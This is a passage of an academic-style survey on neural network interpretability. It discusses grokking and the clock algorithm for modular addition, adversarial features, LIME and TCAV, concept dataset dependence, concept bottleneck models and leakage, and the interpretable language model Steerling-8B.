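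A clock face shows the idea. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 2 is at 60 degrees. The remainder of 8 + 6 after division by 12 is indeed 2. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them with these identities:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
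sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

Here a and b are the two inputs, and w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The network then scores every possible answer c:

```
cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)
```

This score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. With only one frequency, however, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network adds up the scores for five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The wrong values of c that score close to 1 are different for each frequency, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

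Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the five cosine waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, but keeping only those five cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this work as an example of an explanation that matches the model's own steps.

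The account also revealed progress that the network's outputs had hidden. The network memorised its training examples early on but did badly on all other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them shot up. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier copies of the network and deleted the five frequencies from their outputs. From about pass 1,400, the deletion increasingly hurt performance on the training examples, so the network was already building the circle method while its test results looked flat. Barez and colleagues call grokking the setting where this kind of measurement has been demonstrated most completely. But the measure needs an analysis of the finished network, so it could not have given advance warning here.

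*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that some networks use a different method, the "pizza", which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. It also showed that small changes in a network's width or its use of attention can switch it from one method to the other, and that some networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza method side by side.

The clock and pizza methods are hard to tell apart by how well their formulas fit. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that the formulas for either method explain 81% of the variance in artificial outputs made with the other. The paper's own networks did use the clock method. Adding the pizza formulas barely improved the fit, and the trigonometric function alone gave the right answer for every pair held back from training.

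McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to find a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of possible answers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the output is the answer that best fits the active neurons. They found this in both kinds of transformer and in simpler networks, with up to four layers.

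As with Othello, the network's variables matched concepts people already had names for, but these came from trigonometry rather than from the way people add.

### Patterns that people don't see

A small, carefully chosen change to a photo's pixels can make an image classifier call a dog a cat, although people see no difference. Many researchers regarded these adversarial examples as a defect of the networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the altered pixels contain real evidence for "cat" that people don't perceive.

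Their definitions are for a choice between two classes, where the label y is 1 or −1. A feature f assigns a number to every image x. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst small change δ that an attacker could make:

```
useful:  average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0
robust:  average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0
```

A useful feature that isn't robust helps with ordinary photos, but a tiny change can turn it against the right answer.

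To test whether a network can learn from such features alone, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each photo in an ordinary training set. They altered the pixels slightly until a standard classifier chose that class, then relabelled the photo to match. To a person, the resulting photos look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these photos and tested it on normal photos with correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 87.9% on a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection. Training on the original photos gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

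Some of the accuracy might have come from traces of the visible features that still matched the new labels, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that a small part of it did. Another version of the experiment guarded against this by giving all photos of one class the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in them pointed to the wrong answer. The networks still reached 43.7% and 64.4% accuracy.

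Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model relies on such patterns, nobody should expect explanations of it to be both meaningful to people and faithful. Methods that make an explanation look more sensible hide part of what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues proposed building human preferences into training, which changes the model instead of the vocabulary used to explain it.

Later papers narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for examples of this kind. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to the word "features" because, if the patterns were as useful as ordinary image features, networks should be able to learn good general-purpose representations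 from them alone. Neither point refutes the main result that classifiers can learn to recognise normal photos from patterns people don't see.

This is the hardest of the three cases for anyone who wants to explain models in existing human concepts, because nobody had a word that described the patterns. But it also gives little support to explaining models with their own features, since the experiment shows that the patterns exist and that classifiers use them, but not what any of them is.

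### Objections

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to compress a network's calculations as well as be faithful to them. If faithfulness were enough, the best explanation would be a full printout of the calculations, which is useless. The printout for 100 plus 20 covers only that sum, while the circle method covers all 12,769 pairs of numbers in a few lines.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, put the trade-off into a formula:

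```
score(E) = log(Acc(E)) − k(E)
```

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is the complexity of E. The preferred explanation is one whose score no small edit can improve. The full printout has a high Acc(E), but every operation in it adds to k(E). However, different measures of complexity, such as the number of things an explanation mentions or the length of the shortest program that produces it, can rank explanations differently.

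Compression also requires human judgment, because somebody has to decide what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and they reject the hope of understanding a network without any human theory. Even a sparse autoencoder is built on the assumptions that only a few features are active at a time and that they combine by addition. So their position is that explanations can involve human choices, but what the network computes should constrain those choices.

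A critic can also doubt that a network has one correct set of features. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two research teams that analysed the same model on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. The clock and pizza algorithms are less of a problem, since two networks may simply work differently. When two accounts of one network conflict, either at least one is wrong or they are compatible at a more abstract level, as McCracken and colleagues found for addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument from success supports the claim that an explanation is roughly right better than it supports the claim that no other could be.

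Finally, people may be unable to understand the correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model depends on it and people could never understand it, and they say that interpretability research may be fundamentally flawed if models rely on many such concepts. They conjecture that people can understand networks that generalise. The strong version of the conjecture covers everything important in a model's behaviour and the weak version covers most of it, but they give no argument for either. They could still reply that an account in familiar words doesn't become true just because people can't understand the true one.

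Othello and modular addition can't settle the question, because people invented both tasks and already had words for what the networks computed. Both networks were also tiny. Nanda, Chan and colleagues note that their analysis of modular addition took a lot of manual work, though a single mechanism solves the task, and that larger models use many more mechanisms on much harder problems.

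## The case for explaining with human concepts

Supporters of human concepts argue that an explanation should be useful to the person who asks for it. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, the explanation "Your debts are large for your income" uses ideas the applicant already has, so the applicant can check it, dispute it or pay off a debt. "Direction 4,117 was high" may be true, but it means nothing to the applicant. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, treats explanation as communication that gives a particular audience information about what caused an outcome. On this view, the audience understands the outcome if it can use that information.

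Every explanation also loses detail, as even Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept, so it makes sense to drop the detail the audience couldn't use.

An explanation in human concepts must still be true. Fleisher holds that a bank owes the applicant the real reason for its decision, so an explanation about debts fails, however clear it is, if the model relied on something else. The methods below are therefore designed to find facts about the model that can be stated in people's own terms.

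### LIME: which parts of the input mattered

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that explains one prediction at a time. It works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Describe the input as a list of readable parts, each either present (1) or absent (0). For a text the parts are words, and for a photo they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The model itself may use quite different features.
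2. Make many altered copies with some parts missing, by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to these scores, giving more importance to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Show the user the parts with the largest weights.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

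```
L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where  L(f, g, π) = sum over copies z of  π(z) · (f(z) − g(z'))²
```

Here f is the model, z' is the list of ones and zeros for the copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from x. The fit term L measures how badly g matches the model near x. The complexity term Ω(g) penalises explanations that are too long to read. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for explanations with at most K parts and to infinity for longer ones, so K is the maximum length.

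In an invented example, a classifier scores how likely a message containing the words "Posting" and "reason" is to be about atheism. The score is 0.9 with both words, 0.8 with only "Posting", 0.1 with only "reason" and 0 with neither. The sum 0.8 × "Posting" + 0.1 × "reason" matches all four scores. If K is 1, LIME keeps only "Posting", and the shorter explanation fits slightly less well.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of new messages right. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who can read the explanation can see that the classifier shouldn't be trusted, despite its accuracy.

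Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a model calls sepia-toned photos "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why, because the tone isn't in any one patch. Using a weighted sum also limits what an explanation can show. The OR/AND model from earlier outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. If all four cases count equally, the best linear fit is a constant 0.5 with no weight on either input, although changing either input always changes the answer. LIME can at least measure how well its sum fits the altered copies and warn the user when the fit is poor.

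LIME's terms are readable, but they are parts of the input, so a highlighted patch on a zebra's flank is as ambiguous as a heat map.

### TCAV: did the concept matter?

Kim and colleagues test the concept itself. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), begins with the probe described earlier, which compares striped things with random photos and yields a direction v for "striped". For each zebra photo, TCAV then measures whether a tiny step along v would raise or lower the zebra score:

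```
S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v
```

In this formula, f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which computes the zebra score from that activation. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive.

For an invented network with only two numbers in its activation, let v be (0.6, 0.8):

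| Zebra photo | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | (1, −0.7) | 0.6 − 0.56 = 0.04 |
| C | (−0.5, 1) | −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 |
| E | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of each value, so photo B contributes as much as photo E, although its sensitivity is 35 times smaller.

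Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photos for comparison each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" failed this test even though it had scored high for zebras.

They also tested TCAV in a case where they could find out the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. To see whether each network had learned to use the picture or the caption, they tested it on pictures without captions. The networks still recognised cabs, so they had been relying on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. Fifty people looked at heat maps for two of the networks and correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only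 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The most persuasive example is a model that graded eye photos for damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4. TCAV showed that the model gave weight to a type of aneurysm when predicting grade 1, though doctors associate that sign with a higher grade, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight. She could suggest this correction because the explanation used her own diagnostic terms.

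But TCAV only tests concepts that somebody has thought of. A high score shows that moving along the direction raises the output, but not that the network computes "striped" as a step. The direction also reflects whatever sets the examples apart. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from photos of CEOs and used it to sort images of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest.

### Letting the model suggest the concepts

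Two later methods discover concepts automatically, which Kim and colleagues had left to future work. ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) cuts the photos of a class into patches, groups the patches that produce similar activations, and computes a TCAV score for each group. One group might contain striped hide and another dry grass. CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2023) expresses the activations of many image crops as sums of a few patterns, and can split a pattern into finer ones by going back to an earlier layer.

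In both methods people name the concepts after the model's activations have determined the groups. This reduces the risk of overlooking something the model uses. But people may not have a word for a group, and a name that fits most of its patches may still be wrong about what they have in common for the model. (The SURF benchmark tests how faithful such discovered concepts are.)

### How much depends on the choice of concepts

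Most concept-based methods need a dataset in which people have labelled the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), checked how much the explanation depends on that dataset. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images).

The explanations from ADE20k and Pascal had little in common. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. "Dog" was important for corn fields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. A method that labels single neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. It labeled one neuron a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

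TCAV's directions changed as well. For 32 concepts that occur in both datasets, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet each direction detected its concept well within its own dataset. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a concept's direction as something found in the network, because the network was the same both times. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the directions differ because the datasets have different contents. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend using images similar to the model's training data.

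They also questioned the assumption, behind explanations such as "it's a bathroom because there is a toilet", that the network can recognise toilets more easily than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers on a standard network's activations to detect each concept, and scored them with normalised average precision, which allows for how rare a concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. On a dataset of bird photos, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts that best explained it all scored lower, from 9.6% (screen door) to 39.9% (toilet).

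The pattern has exceptions. The concept "cow" scored 63.7%, while "pasture", the class it helps to explain, scored only 19.2%. A network could also make some use of a concept it detects badly. Still, when every concept in an explanation is harder to detect than the class, the network more likely recognises the scene in some other way, and the concepts merely tend to occur there.

Finally, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and showed each ten images. Participants given concept-based explanations ticked the concepts they saw in each image. The explanations turned the ticks into scores for four scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as the prediction of the model's answer. Another group saw example images for each scene instead.

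| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | not asked | 60.0% |

When participants were offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and told how accurate each was, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from this and the falling recognition rate that 32 concepts is the upper limit. Existing methods use as many as 1,197.

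The figure of 32 concepts is less certain than it sounds, because the study tested no one with more than 32, and going from 8 to 32 hardly changed how well people predicted the model. The last column is more awkward for supporters of human concepts, since concepts beat example images by less than five percentage points and took longer.

Later work has tried to avoid fixed lists of concepts. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey methods in which one language model writes free-form descriptions of what activates parts of another. They consider fixed lists too limited because a model may have learned something that isn't on them. But free-form descriptions have a weakness similar to the one Ramaswamy and colleagues found. The descriptions vary with the wording of the prompt and the model that writes them, and they can cover only what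 the researcher's collected texts allow.

### Trading faithfulness for understandability

If readable explanations have to give up some accuracy, it would help to know how much. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, built a method that lets the user choose. One function translates the network's activations into concepts, and another predicts the network's output from a limited number of those concepts. Training minimises

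```
λ1 · (mismatch with the model's output) + λ2 · (mismatch with human concept labels)
```

The user can choose whether the explanation must match the model's scores for all classes or only its top answer, and how to express the concepts. "Bed: yes" is the easiest to read, a probability such as "bed: 0.74" is harder, and an unrestricted number is the hardest.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tried this on three versions of a scene classifier. When the explanation had to match all the scores, unrestricted numbers always came closest. Switching to yes-or-no concepts increased the average distance from the model's output from 0.93 to 4.20 with 2 classes, from 1.26 to 2.95 with 16, and from 2.20 to 4.12 with 365. But when the explanation of the two-class model only had to match the top answer, the yes-or-no version was closer to the model's scores, with a distance of 7.13 compared with 15.08.

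The choice also changed which concepts appeared. With yes-or-no concepts, an explanation that matched all the scores gave "bed", "building" and "pillow" as the top concepts for "bedroom", with "building" counting against it. An explanation that matched only the top answer gave "cap", "buffet" and "saucepan". Across settings, two explanations of the same scene typically shared one or two of their ten most important concepts.

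UFO measures only output faithfulness. The yes-or-no version predicts the model's outputs from human labels of what is in the picture, without using the network's activations. It can show that the model tends to answer "bedroom" when there is a bed, but it provides no evidence that the network represents beds. An unrestricted number is closer to the network's workings, which makes its label less reliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that such a number may also carry information about other, unlabelled concepts.

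### Are simplified explanations like idealised models in science?

Critics of explaining finished models say that these simplifications are rationalisations. Babic and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such explanations give "ersatz understanding", and Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use simple models for important decisions instead. In Fleisher's reconstruction of the argument, LIME's weighted sum computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. The critics then reason that an explanation with both defects probably provides little understanding, so LIME's explanations provide little.

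Fleisher accepts the facts about LIME but rejects the inference, because good scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. They do, and the law's predictions are somewhat off, but students who learn it understand gases better. Biologists use a model that assumes an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share food. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations.

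According to Fleisher, idealisations and LIME's simplifications help in the same ways. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can also show what doesn't matter. The gas law does this by setting the molecules' interactions to zero, and LIME does it by greying out patches of an image. Finally, they can leave out real causes so that one pattern stands out. The bat model leaves out sexual reproduction to show the long-term benefit of returning favours, and LIME leaves out large changes to an application because applicants mostly want to know about small ones.

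This shows that a simplified explanation can in principle give understanding, but not that any particular one does. Sullivan (2024) begins *SIDEs* with an idealisation that went wrong. In a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution, the modellers saved computation by assuming that nitrogen from roads travels only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The assumption shifted blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed it. Like the gas law, this model was simple and deliberately false, so those features can't be what makes the gas law acceptable.

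The gas law differs in that physicists can put back what it leaves out. They can add terms one by one for the interactions between molecules. These terms make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, but they matter at high pressure, where physicists use another equation. Physicists can therefore check under which conditions the omission is harmless.

Sullivan proposes two comparable tests for explanations. The first is whether the simplified model gives the same output as the original on every input. In a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. The second is whether the model's decision stays the same after everything the explanation marks as irrelevant is removed. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run this exact test, but earlier work suggested that some explanations would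 fail it. Slack and colleagues had built classifiers whose most important feature didn't show up in explanations by LIME or by SHAP, a related method that uses game theory to divide the credit among input features.

The trick works because LIME's altered copies often look unlike real inputs. A classifier can detect the copies and give innocuous outputs only for them. The weighted sum then fits the copies well, so LIME's measure of fit doesn't reveal the problem. Ordinary classifiers aren't built to do this, but they may still respond oddly to photos full of grey patches, and a good fit to those responses is weak evidence of how they classify real photos.

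Fleisher discusses a version of this objection, which is that in physics the simple law can be derived from the more accurate theory as a special case, whereas LIME's sum can't be derived from the network. Fleisher replies that some respectable idealised models can't be derived either. That is a fair answer about derivation, but LIME still needs some kind of check. Fleisher agrees that it should meet the same standards of evidence as scientific models, and concedes that many current uses may fail them, partly because LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same decision.

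Such a check should be easier for neural networks than for gases or bats, because researchers can run a network as often as they like and change its activations as well as its inputs. The analogy therefore gives supporters of human concepts a reasonable standard, but they have to show that each explanation meets it. Oh (2024) takes this position in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defending such explanations provided that researchers acknowledge they are approximate and test them rigorously.

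Physicists also know where the gas law is false, but a loan applicant can't tell which parts of an explanation are simplified. Sullivan suggests that using several methods might be safer than using one, since an attack designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP. But nobody has a rule for what to conclude when the methods conflict, and several explanations at once can confuse the people they are for.

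## Building models that compute with human concepts

Researchers fitted the explanations in the last section to models that were already trained, and those models may not compute anything like the concepts people asked about. Researchers could instead build a model whose internal features are concepts people already have, so that an explanation can be both faithful and understandable.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best-known argument for building models that compute with human concepts. If a readable model always agreed with the black box it explains, it could replace the black box. So an explanation that people need alongside a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and since nobody knows which one, Rudin sees no reason to trust either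 model. Rudin concludes that for decisions about bail or medical treatment, people should use a model they can read directly, such as a short list of rules.

An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal record, which correlate with race in the American data. The rule "this person will be arrested because they are black" might imitate such a model quite well, even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too.

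Rudin's argument applies to explanations that stand in for a whole model. A narrower statement, such as the finding that the eye-disease model gave weight to aneurysms when it predicted grade 1, can be true without standing in for the model.

### A layer of named concepts

A list of rules works when the inputs already mean something to people, but a rule about a single pixel would be useless. For data like images, *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea in which the network first predicts readable concepts and then computes its answer from those alone.

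1. People label the training photos with concepts as well as answers.
2. An engineer resizes one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one neuron per concept, and training pushes each neuron to match its concept's labels.
3. A second, smaller model computes the answer from these neurons.
4. When the model is in use, a person who sees a wrong concept score can overwrite it, and the second model recomputes the answer.

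A hypothetical bird classifier uses three concepts, "black", "hooked beak" and "webbed feet". For a photo of a cormorant, it scores them 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, so it fails to detect the beak and the feet. A birdwatcher notices the beak and changes its score from 0.1 to 1.

| Species | Formula | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 2 × black − hooked − webbed | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Cormorant | black + hooked + webbed | 1.2 | 2.1 |
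| Duck | 2 × webbed − black − hooked | −0.6 | −1.5 |

The model's answer changes from "crow" to "cormorant". The birdwatcher can also see why the first answer was "crow", because the formula is the model's actual last step. The part that turns pixels into "hooked beak" is still an ordinary network. In Barbiero and colleagues' account of inference equivariance, the concept labels are meant to ensure a sound translation between model and user.

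Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. They trained the two parts in three ways. The separate version learned to predict species from the true concept labels, the sequential version learned to predict them from the scores of the trained concept network, and the joint version trained both parts at once.

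| Model | Typical error in knee grade (0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment simulated a radiologist who always agreed with them. But when Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with too little weight on the concept labels, replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. Its neurons were still named after concepts, but the second part of the model was using them for something else.

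### Concept leakage

Researchers call this problem concept leakage. A concept's score leaks when it carries information about something other than the concept. In the bird classifier, a score of 0.2 for "webbed feet" should mean only that webbed feet are unlikely. But the network might give 0.2 to photos with a lake in the background and 0.1 to photos with a field, and the second part could learn to use that difference to identify the bird. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to webbed feet when the model was using the background.

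In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to score just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always no. They then froze that network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The second network got 69% right, when guessing should have given 50%.

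The scores are probabilities that depend on how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores roughly indicate where an image lies among the others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" score tracked the main direction along which the images vary, with a correlation of −0.72, and that this direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The concept network had never been trained on odd and even, so joint training can't be the only cause of leakage.

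The obvious remedies didn't work either. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model an extra, unnamed neuron to hold whatever the named concepts missed, but the named concepts still leaked information, and the extra neuron didn't reliably learn the missing concept. Making the concept scores uncorrelated failed because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the fine gradations, but a moderate number of yes-or-no answers can still carry a lot of information about an image, even when the questions are meaningless.

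High accuracy on the concepts is no protection, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out, so later work tries to measure leakage directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares what the model's score for a concept reveals about the answer with what the true label reveals:

```
leakage = I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)
```

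Here Ĉ is the model's score, C the true label, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. A low value can be misleading, though. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed a score of this kind for four designs and got 0.05 to 0.11 for three and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth design predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't explain the answer even though they don't leak.

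Newer designs try to close the gap by changing how the model is built. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the concept scores with plain text. A frozen multimodal model writes several captions for the photo, and a separately trained classifier works from them. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the concepts but models how they depend on each other, and tests the result in two ways. Without leakage, shuffling the concepts should reduce accuracy to chance, and replacing the model's concept predictions with the true values should not reduce accuracy. The new design showed no leakage on these tests, while an earlier model that uses continuous concept scores leaked strongly.

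### Do readable models perform worse?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and there is good evidence for this when the data are tables of meaningful quantities. Three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. On a project to predict electrical failures in New York, Rudin's team found that the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped more than changing the algorithm, because it let the team find errors in the data.

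Whether image models lose accuracy by using human concepts depends on the concepts. The knee models lost none, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The bird models' error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the standard network's. The joint version came closest, but it could also change its concepts to fit the answers. The concept models did better when Koh and colleagues gave each species its own kind of background in training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. They got about 48% of the birds wrong, compared with 63% for the standard network, which had relied more on the backgrounds.

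Models lose much more accuracy when the list of concepts is short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A model designed not to leak identified only 48% of the birds, while another model, with 500 unnamed neurons beside the 22 named ones, identified 73%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a practical model needs some leakage because most real lists of concepts are incomplete, so designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it.

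An extra training penalty provides this control. It applies to any wrong answer the model still gives when the true values replace all its concept scores. This trains the model to respond properly to the named concepts and to use the other neurons for what those concepts leave out. With the penalty, corrections improved the model's answers. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species also matched those of the non-leaking model, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

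That is good evidence that people can still correct such a model, but weaker evidence that they can understand it, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The jump from 48% to 73% came from something the list of 22 concepts does not describe. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that the non-leaking model's explanation is no more complete, since it uses just as few concepts, and that model gets far more birds wrong.

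### Training models so that explanations can be checked

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that neither intrinsic nor post-hoc approaches guarantee faithfulness. Their objection to intrinsic designs resembles the problem of leakage. Neural modular networks, for instance, answer a question by running a readable program of sub-networks with names like "filter" and "find-max-num", but there is little assurance that each sub-network does what its name says. With post-hoc methods, researchers keep proposing explanations that others later debunk, and without a guarantee of faithfulness, nobody could recognise a faithful method if they had one.

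They describe three alternatives, all of which leave the architecture free and change the training.

- *Train the model to suit the explanation.* One network might select the important words in a text while another learns to predict from those words alone. But the selector can cheat. It could pick the first word of every good review and the last word of every bad one, and the choice itself would then give away the answer.
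- *Train the model so that faithfulness is measurable.* If an explanation says certain words mattered, deleting them should change the prediction. This test is unreliable on an ordinary model, which has never seen text with holes in it, so the remedy is to include such text in training. Researchers have done this with the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2. Finding the explanation that scores best is still hard, because there are so many sets of words to try.
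- *Train the model to explain itself.* Chatbots already do this fluently, but they learned from explanations that people wrote, and people can't see how the model works. Madsen and colleagues knew of no way to make these explanations faithful.

The deletion test is the most useful of these for settling disputes because it can show that an explanation is wrong. However, like a heat map, it is limited to input features.

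### Language models with concept layers

Concept layers reached language models late. Most early versions handled narrow tasks such as classifying reviews, where a short list of concepts may be enough. A general model has to predict the next word in any kind of text, and the small story-writing models described earlier did very badly with only 623 concepts.

The largest attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built it. Andreas Madsen is the first author of both papers, and Steerling-8B combines a concept layer with training on text with holes. To get the concepts, the team had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into about 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to label the rest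 of the training text. Just before the output, Steerling-8B rewrites its activation as a sum, so the score of every possible next word splits exactly into three parts:

```
word score = known concepts + discovered concepts + remainder
```

The discovered concepts are roughly 100,000 further directions that the model learns without labels. The split is exact whatever the parts contain, so a model could put everything into the remainder. To discourage this, the team randomly removed the remainder during training. They also limited leakage by sometimes replacing the model's own scores with the true concept labels.

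In a series of smaller models spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the concept layer caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed the same across that range. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The smaller models are the better test of the layer's effect, because the team compared versions with and without it.

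It is less clear how much of the output the known concepts explain. Barbiero and colleagues found that about 500 of the 33,000 known concepts account for almost everything that moves Steerling-8B's prediction. They left the discovered concepts out of the calculation, so the result doesn't show how much of the full model's output depends on those. Five hundred is still far more than the 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed as a limit for readers, and cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse.

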